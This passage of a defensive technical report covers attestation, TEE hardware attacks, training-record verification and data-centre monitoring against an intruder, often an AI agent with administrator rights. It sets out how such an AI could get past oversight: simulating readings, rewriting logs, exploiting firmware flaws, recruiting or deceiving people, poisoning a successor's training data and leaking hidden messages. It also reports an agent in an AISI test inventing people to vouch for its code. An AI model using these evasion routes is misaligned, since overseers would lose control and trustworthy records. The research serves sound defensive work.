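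*Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach* (2017) accounts for an intruder who tries to learn the changes from the readings while also inventing false ones. The defender keeps changing the system so that what the intruder has learned goes out of date. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) also considers switching parts of the existing plant between several modes, which avoids the extra system but requires altering equipment that people depend on.

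*Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) recommends the moving target defence when the intruder may control both the commands and the readings. The table summarises what each defence can do.

| What the intruder has | Ordinary detector | Watermark | Moving target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old readings, but no view of the commands | Often misses the attack | Detects it | Detects it |
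| An accurate model of the ordinary plant, the commands and the readings | Misses it | Can miss it | Detects it if the changes stay secret |
| All of this and the secret changes | Misses it | Can miss it | Misses it |

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of this work assumes that simple equations can describe the plant's behaviour. Researchers have recently tried to relax that assumption. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) deals with plants whose response isn't proportional to the command, and *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) puts watermarks and moving targets in a single mathematical framework.

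In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) applied watermarking to camera images. They simulated a robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting a moving human arm, and an attack that fed the robot old images. No simple equation predicts what a camera will see, so they trained a neural network to predict a compressed version of the next images from the robot's commands.

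*DynaMark* (2025), a design for machine tools, adjusts the strength of its watermark to the situation and to the detector's current confidence that an attack is under way.

| Result in 30 simulated runs | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Replays detected, with no earlier alarm | 0 | 29 |
| Clean runs wrongly flagged | 0 | 6 |

The median delay before detection was 1.23 seconds. In a separate test, the robot came within 3 centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 attacked runs. When the detector could stop the robot, it never came that close, though two of the 30 stops came before the attack began.

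The false alarms are a serious weakness, because at these rates about 95% of alarms would be false if one run in a hundred were an attack. The result also depends on the assumptions that the intruder couldn't observe the watermark and that the robot's measurements of its own position and speed were trustworthy. The test therefore shows that watermarking can work with images, but provides little evidence about how well it would work against an intruder who has taken over the robot's computer.

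### Recordings and simulations

Weerakkody and colleagues compare a watermark to a nonce, a random number that one computer sends another to check that the reply is new. Attestation hardware signs such numbers for the same reason. A recording can't contain the reply to a random number chosen after it was made. But a nonce shows only that the reply is new, so an intruder who receives the number and can work out the expected reply will also pass the check.

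To simulate a plant, an intruder needs the current challenge, a good enough model of the plant, and enough time to compute each answer before it is due. The model used to be hard to get. Langner thinks that Stuxnet's creators must have tested Stuxnet on a working cascade filled with uranium gas. An AI agent that administers a plant might have years of the plant's commands and readings to learn from, and the network that Parameshwaran and colleagues trained for the defender shows that such a model can be learned even for images.

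Learning a model of the plant may also leave traces. *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026) examines whether a defender can detect an intruder who is still learning, on an industrial network where messages must arrive on a strict schedule. An intruder who only has to read old records on a server would be harder to detect, because reading them wouldn't disturb the plant.

The intruder's model only has to be as accurate as the verifier's measurements. If the readings are coarse or noisy, a rough simulation will pass. More precise or more varied measurements make simulation harder, especially if the intruder doesn't know which ones the verifier will use. A data centre's power draw could be one such measurement if the verifier's own meter records it.

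An auditor could also challenge an organisation's logs, for example by sending an unannounced test email and checking whether the mail log records it. A log replayed from last week would fail, so passing shows that the log is live. It doesn't show that the log is complete, because an intruder who controls the mail server could record the test email and leave out a different one.

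## Hardware that vouches for a machine's state

When an auditor sends a test email to check a mail log, the evidence comes from software that the intruder may control. Attestation gets some of that evidence from separate hardware. A security chip keeps a record of the software the machine has loaded and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. If the chip works as intended, an intruder with every password on the machine can't make it sign a false record.

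### Measuring each program before it runs

On most computers, the chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which may be a separate component or a protected part of the processor. It contains registers that each hold one hash. A program can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only "extend" a register, which means giving the chip a measurement (the hash of some program) to combine with the value already there. If pᵢ is the i-th program the machine loads, the new value is

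rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁, H(pᵢ))

where r₀ is 0 when the machine starts.

In a measured boot, the first program is part of the firmware. Before it runs the second program, it hashes that program and extends the register with the hash. The second program does the same for the third, and so on until the operating system is running.

Suppose an intruder has altered the loader, the program that starts the operating system. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

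| Program loaded | Register after a normal start | Register with an altered loader |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 4d07 | 4d07 |
| Loader | 91fa | c35e |
| Operating system | 0be2 | 7a18 |

The firmware measured the altered loader before running it, so the register already held c35e when the intruder's code started. That code can extend the register with any measurement. But to end at 0be2, it would need a value x for which H(c35e, x) = 0be2, and finding one is infeasible.

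The register's value also depends on the order in which programs load. If a and b are the measurements of two programs, loading them in that order gives H(H(0, a), b), while the reverse order gives H(H(0, b), a), a different hash. Nobody can change the recorded order afterwards, because the chip has no command for undoing a step. Only a restart sets the register to 0, and then the firmware starts measuring again.

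The three log entries in the earlier example formed the same kind of chain, but a forger who controlled that machine could replace the last hash. A TPM prevents that, so its register works like a checkpoint kept inside the machine.

A remote verifier can then check the machine in four steps:

1. The verifier sends a random number.
2. The TPM signs that number together with the register's value. The machine returns the signature and a list of everything it measured.
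3. The verifier checks the random number, and checks the signature using a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.
4. The verifier recomputes the register's value from the list, and compares each measurement with the hashes of software it accepts.

The machine can keep the list in ordinary memory, since an edited list would not produce the signed value. The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old signature.

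Nothing measures the first program, so it has to be stored where the intruder can't change it. An altered first program could report clean hashes for itself and for everything it loads. The chip's own code can also have flaws. In 2026 TechSpot reported a flaw in the TPM reference code that could let an intruder with elevated privileges read sensitive data on affected AMD systems.

### What a valid signature leaves open

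A valid signature shows that a genuine chip recorded certain programs, in a certain order, since the last restart. It doesn't show that those programs still behave as written. If an intruder later takes over an approved program by exploiting a flaw in it, the register stays the same.

Linux can continue measuring programs as they start, long after the machine has booted. This catches unfamiliar programs, but an AI agent with administrator rights can do a lot with familiar ones. If it rewrites a log with an ordinary text editor, the chip records at most that somebody started the editor.

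Approved software also records whatever it receives, including false readings like Stuxnet's. If the measurements include an AI model's weights, the verifier learns which model the machine loaded, but not what the model did afterward.

Each signature describes the machine at one moment. A verifier who requests one every hour and keeps the replies builds an outside record of the machine's software. The data a TPM signs can include a count of restarts, so the verifier can also notice if someone restarted the machine with other software between two requests and then switched back. In a dispute about last month's emails, such a record might show that the approved mail server was running throughout, but not that its log was complete.

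### Attestation without a security chip

Some researchers tried to verify a machine's state without special hardware. Rick Kennell and Leah Jamieson proposed a method for ordinary computers in 2003. Arvind Seshadri, Adrian Perrig and colleagues introduced SWATT for small embedded devices in 2004 and Pioneer for PCs in 2005.

In SWATT, the verifier sends a random number, and the device has to compute a checksum of its own memory within a time limit. The random number determines the order in which the device reads its memory, so the device can't compute the answer beforehand. An altered device can still produce the right answer, but it has to do extra work to hide the changes to its memory, so the answer should arrive late.

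Suppose an unaltered device solves the puzzle in 2 seconds and an altered one takes 10% longer. The difference is 0.2 seconds, which is easy to measure over a direct cable but not over a network whose delays vary by half a second. Making the puzzle ten times longer would increase the difference to 2 seconds.

A longer puzzle also gives the device more time to get help. The time limit assumes that the device does the work alone. If the device can pass the puzzle to a faster machine, a prompt answer proves nothing, and a longer puzzle increases the faster machine's advantage. The verifier also has to know exactly what hardware is answering, since a slightly faster processor could make up for the extra work.

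Umesh Shankar, Monica Chew and Doug Tygar published attacks on Kennell and Jamieson's method in 2004 and argued that such side effects are not enough to authenticate software. In 2009 Claude Castelluccia and colleagues published attacks on SWATT and a related scheme, but Perrig and Leendert van Doorn disputed their conclusions.

These schemes are also secure only if nobody finds a faster way to compute the checksum. Their designers optimised the code carefully, but it is hard to prove that no faster version exists. An AI that is good at optimising code might find one, and the verifier would have no way to tell. Software-only attestation is therefore a poor choice against a capable AI, except perhaps for a simple device that is cabled directly to the verifier and can't reach any other machine.

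### Protected areas inside the processor

Measured boot records all the software a machine starts with, and the verifier has to trust all of it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces how much the verifier has to trust by running a program in an isolated area of the processor, where the rest of the machine can't reach the program's data. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, TEEs are meant to protect their contents even from attackers who fully control the system's software, including its hypervisor.

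Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program. Its newer system TDX protects whole virtual machines, as does AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and measures its software at startup. On request, it signs a report containing that measurement, so a customer can check what is running before sending any data.

A TEE could protect the keys of a forward-secure log from an administrator, including an AI agent that acts as one. Putting the agent's harness inside the TEE would help more, because every tool call would then have to pass through a program the agent couldn't alter. Even then, tools outside the TEE could return false results.

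### TEEs for AI and private clouds

AI companies are interested in TEEs because they want to run models on other people's computers without exposing the models or the users' data. Georgia Tech lists training proprietary AI models among existing uses of TEEs. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip with TEE features, shipped in 2023, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. A year later, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were promoting TEEs for AI in their clouds.

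Some AI services combine attestation with public logs. One is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes measurements of the servers' software in a log that can only grow, and lets researchers inspect the software. A phone encrypts its request so that only servers that attest to running logged software can read it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute works much like a browser that rejects certificates missing from the public logs. To give one user's data to altered software, Apple would have to list that software in a public log, where researchers could find it, or forge the attestation. Since Apple also makes the hardware, users still have to trust the company not to have built in a way to forge attestations.

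Attestation identifies the software, but not necessarily the machine at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A user can verify a genuine server and still send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. One of the affected systems was Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp.

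### The hardware attacks of 2025

In 2025 two research teams broke TEEs in three attacks, using cheap homemade equipment. Each attack required an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Each attack also required control of the server's software, which an intruder has after a full-system compromise.

The year before, a team had shown that it could fake AMD's attestation reports by tampering with memory modules. The attack, called BadRAM, used equipment that cost less than $10, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*.

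Some of the same researchers developed the Battering RAM attack. Its interposer cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities involved. SecurityWeek reports that the attack broke both SGX and SEV-SNP, and that the interposer could stay inactive to avoid detection. Intel (2025) acknowledges that the attack could expose the keys SGX uses for attestation.

WireTap also targeted SGX, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the team extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

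The WireTap team then extended its work to DDR5, the type that current servers use, in an attack called TEE.fail. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe building theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts. The effects differed by vendor:

- **Intel.** The researchers extracted attestation keys from machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With these keys, they could forge reports for both SGX and TDX.
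- **NVIDIA.** They presented an attestation from another computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's check while running AI software with no protection.
- **AMD.** They extracted secret keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, though not the keys AMD uses for attestation.

An attacker can use a key stolen from one Intel machine to sign a forged report about any machine. If a verifier accepts every genuine Intel chip, the attacker could extract the key from a server they bought, without needing access to the victim's data centre.

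### How the vendors replied

In response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. In its more detailed reply to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel said that newer processors have an optional mode that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It also advised anyone relying on attestation to find out how well a machine is physically protected, and pointed out that owners can show which machines they control.

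AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because physical attacks were out of scope. It had given the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to a report from a group that included some of the Battering RAM researchers.

Intel and AMD were consistent with what they had published years before, and a fix would be difficult. Chuang and colleagues explain that when Intel extended SGX from PCs to large servers, it gave up some of the earlier version's protection against tampering and replay so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel told them that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

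But many customers use TEEs because they don't trust the machine's operator, who has the easiest physical access to it. For those customers, the physical attacks that vendors exclude are the ones that matter most. Chuang and colleagues found this mismatch in several cryptocurrency services, some of which let anyone join with a machine kept anywhere.

After the disclosure, some of these services began to check that a machine was in a trusted data centre, or to accept only listed processors. With such a list, an attacker could use a stolen key only if it came from a listed processor.

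### New attacks in 2026

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious cloud host access virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP and forge their attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time and required neither physical access nor a program running inside the victim's virtual machine. The attacker did need control of the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the server, but SEV-SNP is supposed to protect virtual machines even then.

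AMD treated this as a flaw and fixed it. The researchers reported it in August 2025, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) dates the fixes for its main server processors to November and December. The notice also lists the firmware version that a verifier should require. AMD derives its signing keys partly from the firmware version, so a processor with old firmware can't meet that requirement just by reporting the new version.

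In September, another team disclosed DDRop, an attack on DDR5 memory. The attacker needs brief physical access once, to install an interposer, and then works entirely through software. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts costing $159, excluding development and labour. The team used the attack to forge TDX attestations, so that a virtual machine with a backdoor passed as a trusted one.

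DDRop exploits a gap like the one behind Stuxnet's replayed readings. The processor can confirm that memory is encrypted, but not that it is current, so it may accept old data as new. The optional Intel mode that helps against Battering RAM blocks some uses of DDRop, but attackers can still forge attestations. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers could also copy a victim's memory and then restore the original data, leaving the victim with no sign of tampering.

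ETH Zurich's next attack on SEV-SNP became public in November. *Mior* (2026) calls it a software-only attack, but it requires a device such as a graphics card in the server, and control of the hypervisor and firmware. Servers that run AI models usually have graphics cards. In the researchers' test, a malicious virtual machine's attestation reports described a harmless one. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD dated one fix August 12 and planned to send server makers another in December. A separate attack, Skyfall, recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected virtual machine.

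| Attack | What the attacker needs besides control of the software | Cost of equipment | Attestations forged or exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access | About $50 | Intel SGX |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, with NVIDIA's reused from another machine |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the firmware | None | AMD SEV-SNP |
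| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit | $159 in parts | Intel TDX |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the firmware and a device such as a graphics card | None if the server has one | AMD SEV-SNP |

In February, Intel (2026) also announced fixes for high-severity software flaws in TDX, at least one of which the hypervisor could exploit, and it published a second notice in August (Intel, 2026). Neither company's record suggests that such flaws will stop appearing.

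A few signs suggest that AMD is taking physical attacks more seriously. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists fixes for one such attack, although the company still considers it outside SEV-SNP's guarantees. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) describes physical protection built into the silicon, but apparently for a line of reprogrammable chips and not for the server processors that researchers have been attacking.

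### An intruder with software access only

Attestation is most useful against an intruder who has no physical access to the machine. Every interposer attack requires someone to install the device, so an AI agent that controls only software has to find a flaw in the firmware or the processor, like those exploited in Fabricked and Mior.

How realistic this is depends on what the agent controls. An agent confined to a rented virtual machine controls neither the hypervisor nor the firmware beneath it. An agent that administers an organisation's own servers may control both, especially if it is responsible for installing firmware updates. In that case it could also delay the updates that would stop it, although a verifier who requires the new version would notice.

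A verifier can't require a fix that doesn't exist yet. AMD's server processors were vulnerable to Fabricked for at least three months after the researchers reported it, and probably for years before. An AI that is good at finding flaws might discover one before the vendor does and exploit it secretly. Attestations collected in that period would look valid and stay in the verifier's files. After learning of a flaw, the verifier should reconsider old attestations and reject new ones from unpatched machines.

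Using hardware from two vendors would reduce this risk. If an Intel machine and an AMD machine run by different administrators both have to attest to the same log, the intruder has to find a flaw in each. This would help less if the same agent administers both machines, since that agent would already have the software control that these attacks require.

### An intruder who can enlist a person

With someone's help, an intruder could use inexpensive equipment, but getting the right person to the right server is difficult. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders, tampering with hardware before delivery, and government-compelled access as possible routes. Compelled access is especially relevant to hardware proposed for verifying agreements on AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, think such hardware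 may have to resist even states.

An AI agent might hire a contractor, deceive a technician or work with an employee who has their own motives. In the cyber test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several people to vouch for its code. Persuading someone to open a server is a bigger step, and none of the incidents reported in 2026 involved it. But DDRop requires only one short visit, and the helper might not understand what the device does.

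Verifiers who expect a determined intruder should treat physical security as part of attestation. They would need to know which building each processor is in and who can reach it, and to reject reports from any processor they haven't accounted for. Locked racks and a rule against working on servers alone would make physical access harder to arrange.

A visit also leaves evidence that an intrusion through software alone would not. An AI that controls the whole organisation might be able to erase the door records and camera footage, but the helper would still remember the visit, and the interposer would stay in the server until somebody removed it.

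## Checking an AI data centre without trusting its records

Attestation depends on a chip that both sides trust. Governments that agreed to limit AI development might not trust each other's chips, software or logs, so researchers have looked for ways to check an AI data centre without relying on any of these. In these methods, a prover runs the site and declares what its machines did, and an outside verifier tries to establish whether the declaration is true and complete.

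This research mostly assumes that the prover controls the site's machines and records, which is close to a full-system compromise. But the researchers were thinking of states or companies that distrust each other, so it is an inference that their methods also apply to an AI that has taken over a site.

Checking a site that an AI has taken over could be harder or easier than checking one run by a cheating state. Much of the research assumes a "covert adversary", who cheats only when detection is unlikely. An AI that expected to be shut down anyway might have less to lose from being caught. But the site's human owners would presumably want to help the verifier, whereas a cheating state would not.

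### Rerunning parts of a training run

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each calculated from a batch of data. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers keep evidence of this process to settle disputes over stolen models and to check the work of untrusted computers that share a training run.

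The developer saves a copy of the weights every k steps, and records the settings, the data used in each step and a hash of that data. The verifier loads one of the saved copies, repeats the next k steps and compares the result with the next saved copy. If W is the developer's copy and W′ is the verifier's, the developer passes when

d(W, W′) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance.

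The check needs a tolerance because hardware and low-level software introduce small differences between runs that use the same data and settings. Jia and colleagues measured these differences on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained separately. For a small image classifier, repeating one step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run of 78,000 steps gave an error of about 0.96, so the rerun ended almost as far from the original as a separately trained model would. Settings that reduce the randomness lowered this to 0.57, but they slowed training and made the model less accurate. They didn't help with a larger model.

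The verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training. Saving the weights once per pass through the data, as many developers already do, kept the error well below 1.

To save effort, the verifier reruns only the few stretches of each pass in which the weights changed most. If a pass has 390 steps and the developer saves the weights every 10, checking five stretches means repeating 50 steps, or about 13% of the training. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a record that passed this check would take at least as much computing as training the model.

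### The assumptions that failed

They overestimated how much computation a forgery would need. Another team soon published forgeries that needed less, though these worked only with certain settings that the verifier could easily change. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, then found forgeries that needed even less computation and didn't depend on those settings. Their team included all seven people who had proposed the scheme.

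Two assumptions had failed:

- **A single tolerance is suitable for the whole run.** A forged record passed even when the verifier checked every saved change. Making each change in it took less computing than running the model once on a batch of data, and no training at all.
- **The largest changes represent the rest.** When the forger knew how many changes the verifier would check, the verifier always ended up checking genuine ones. This took some real training, but less than an honest record.

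Fang and colleagues also examined whether someone with the finished model could produce a completely valid record for less than the cost of training. They found no practical way, but couldn't prove that none exists.

An improved rule, which adjusts the tolerance to the size of each change, stopped all the attacks known at the time, but the researchers concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without understanding more about how training works. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed making a version that resists forgery as a problem for future research.

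The students who forged disks and memory had to make many kinds of trace agree with each other. Here, the verifier checked only one kind of record against a rule the forger knew, and had to tolerate small errors.

### Which data a model learned from

Proof-of-learning only has to stop forgers who want to spend less than the cost of training. A state that had trained a model on forbidden data might be willing to spend more than that to hide it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes methods for that case, called proof-of-training-data.

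The developer gives the verifier the training data, the code and the saved weights. The verifier then has to rule out that the developer made up the intermediate weights or substituted a different dataset that would lead to the same final weights.

To make the first kind harder, the developer commits in advance to a random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data, and so can't choose convenient ones afterwards. This works only if the verifier can confirm the commitment, so it resembles a checkpoint held outside the site. An AI that ran the training from the beginning could choose what to commit to but couldn't change it later.

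To detect made-up weights, the verifier can use the fact that models do slightly better on data they have just seen. Training measures how badly a model predicts a piece of data with a number called the loss. Choi and colleagues define the memorisation of a data point d by a model with weights W as

M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen data) − (loss on d)

Suppose a model's average loss on unseen text is 3.0. Its loss on one passage is 2.9 before the stretch of training that supposedly included it and 2.7 afterwards, so its memorisation of the passage, measured as the gap below that average, rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If many passages supposedly used in that stretch show no such rise, the model probably didn't train on them then.

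In experiments with the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, memorisation was on average highest in the first copy saved after the model had seen the data, and then faded. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million. The verifier needs only a small sample of the data, so it can test every stretch of training and rerun only the suspicious ones. This can take as little as 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. To rerun everything, a government would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits.

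The tests caught every attack known at the time from proof-of-learning research, but Choi and colleagues don't claim the tests are provably secure. The verifier also has to see the data and weights, which a company or state might refuse to allow. A check that uses so little compute will almost certainly miss a change to only a few data points. That may be acceptable for a treaty on large training runs, but less so if the worry is that an AI has slipped a few examples into its successor's training data.

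### Reruns that match exactly

Forgers of training records benefited from the tolerance, so removing it would help. The differences between runs come mostly from rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. AI chips add thousands of numbers at once, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling.

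*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that this order is usually predictable. The experiments used standard software to run finished models on several types of NVIDIA chip. Repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different chips, if they used the same chip type, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and batch size (the number of requests handled together). The one exception was some software for compressed models, which adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

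Most of these conditions rarely change, but batch size often does, so the operator would have to record one extra whole number each time the model runs. Earlier methods changed the software to make results independent of batch size, and Cankaya reports that one from 2025 reduced how much work a system could handle by about 20%.

The verifier may not need the same chips as the prover. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA chips, and tested it on a complete run through a small language model. A verifier who doubts the prover's hardware could use such a program to check a sample of its outputs.

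If the verifier can expect an exact match, rounding errors also become evidence, because an operator who secretly used different software or a different type of chip would probably get slightly different digits. But this evidence is incomplete, because some batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size often made no difference when the model was reading texts of more than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests in a batch never affected the results.

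Exact reruns of training are less advanced. *OVIG* (2026) describes them as difficult to use with software optimised for speed, and proposes another check with a tolerance. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model whose training anyone can repeat exactly, one step at a time, on several kinds of processor. Its developers published the data, the code and the weights from every 100th step. Making the training exactly repeatable meant that the most important calculations ran several times slower than with standard software.

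Another approach uses only whole numbers, which a computer can add in any order without rounding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results for a small language model on Apple and AMD processors. A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, gave the same results in all 46 of its layers whether it ran on one machine or several.

Even an exact match only confirms a calculation that the prover declared, and the prover may have run something else without recording it.

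### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into confirming four things: that the prover did the declared work as described, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres.

A well-informed cheat would target the task the verifier does worst. If the verifier had a 90% chance of detecting a violation in three of the tasks but only a 20% chance in the fourth, the cheat would have a 20% chance of being caught.

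To make this harder, Baker and colleagues propose six layers, drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews. Each layer is a set of methods that could cover all four tasks if fully developed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | The verifier may not trust the supplier, and old chips may need replacing |
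| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate the total computing, and the verifier reruns samples of the declared work | The verifier needs new sensors and computers it can trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
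| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Agencies gather information from people, networks and signals | Other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, belong mainly to the network-tap layer. They are proposed devices that would sit next to AI chips and monitor what the chips do, after both sides had inspected the design. Some kinds of hardware could also stop a chip from breaking the rules. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with devices that can also enforce rules, such as requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The attestation failures of 2025 and 2026 suggest that such devices would also be hard to secure against someone with physical access.

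The layers are useful together because they would probably fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each missed half of all violations, only one violation in eight would escape all three. But the layers that depend on people may be less useful against an AI, because they work best when many people know about a violation, and an AI might not have told anyone. Staff could still notice something odd, and they would have less reason to keep quiet than if their own government had ordered the violation.

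### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

An AI that can hide its work inside a data centre may still need to get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every connection between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world.

The verifier would receive only hashes of the traffic, while the prover stored the traffic itself. The verifier could later pick some of the hashes and demand the matching data. The prover would send the data to a secure facility, which would repeat the work and check that the results produced the same hashes. The verifier's staff would never see the data directly.

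If the traffic records include a fraction p of false ones, k random checks find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. This holds regardless of how much traffic there is.

The gateway has several parts:

- A device called an active warden rewrites details such as connection numbers, which could otherwise carry a hidden message. It also sends the traffic out on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can signal through its timing.
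- A hash processor fingerprints the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier.
- Each side has a random number generator, and the warden combines their outputs.
- Optical splitters divide the light in a fibre, so that each side can watch what the other side's equipment sends.

The design avoids relying on a processor that both sides trust. To generate a random number, for example, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's. Suppose the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110. The warden compares them digit by digit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101. If either number is random and secret until both sides have committed, the other side can't control the result. Both sides can then check from the warden's output that it used the right numbers.

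The verifier relies on the hash processor, but a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the processor sends, so the prover can check that it contains only the correct hashes. The splitter contains no software, so an intruder can't reprogram it, and nothing the prover does to its own copy changes the verifier's.

These protections would probably still work if an AI controlled the prover's side of the gateway, because the verifier doesn't rely on that side being honest. The AI could delete the stored traffic, but then it couldn't answer the verifier's requests. As with missing logs, some missing traffic might have an innocent cause.

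The design depends heavily on physical security. Someone has to make sure that data can enter or leave only through the gateway, which means ruling out hidden radio transmitters and signals sent through the power supply. The prover also has to store all the traffic for as long as the agreement requires.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a site with 100,000 AI chips, using deliberately wasteful assumptions. In a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes of hashes and the prover would store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Hard drives for the prover's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the site's cost. Better data management could reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude.

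Nobody has reported building the gateway. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while the site in their example would send out roughly 8,000 times as much. They point out that similar devices for rewriting traffic have worked at high speeds, and they expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. They say security specialists should try to break it.

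Some information could still get out unnoticed. If the reruns have to allow for rounding differences, the researchers estimate that a model's answers could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak a terabyte in under three days. Exact reruns could prevent most of this leakage. Faked hardware failures could leak about a kilobit a day, which is far too little to smuggle out a model but enough to send a short message.

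The gateway also doesn't prevent hidden work inside the site or restrict what people send in. A state that trained a secret model would eventually want to get it out of the site, but an AI might only need to keep running there or send a short command to someone outside.

### What a power meter can rule out

Every calculation uses energy, so a power meter might reveal hidden work that never leaves the site. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work could escape such a meter.

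Declared computation is the work that the prover reports, and covert computation is everything else. Let C_dec and C_cov be the number of operations in each, r_dec and r_cov the average energy per operation, and E₀ the energy used for everything else, such as idle chips and cooling. The total energy is

E = r_dec × C_dec + r_cov × C_cov + E₀

The verifier knows E from the meter and C_dec from the declaration, but not the other quantities. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data, the chip's voltage and where the data is stored. The verifier can therefore raise an alarm only if E exceeds the most energy the declared work could have used. If the declared work used less than that, the prover can use the difference for covert work.

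Kimpson and colleagues express the most covert work that could escape as β, a fraction of what the machine could do in the same period if it ran nothing but declared-format operations. Let h be the share of this capacity that the declared work uses. Energy limits covert work to

s × h + b

where s is the uncertainty in the energy per declared operation, divided by the lowest energy per covert operation, and b is the allowance for uncertain overhead. The machine also has to have time for the covert work, which limits it to

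(1 − h) × γ

where γ is how many covert operations the machine can do in the time of one declared operation. The bound β is the smaller of the two limits.

For an NVIDIA A100 chip, the researchers measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per declared operation, and took 0.51 as the minimum for a covert one. This gives s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or about 2.14. The overhead adds b = 0.26. Covert operations in a more compact number format can run twice as fast, so γ = 2.

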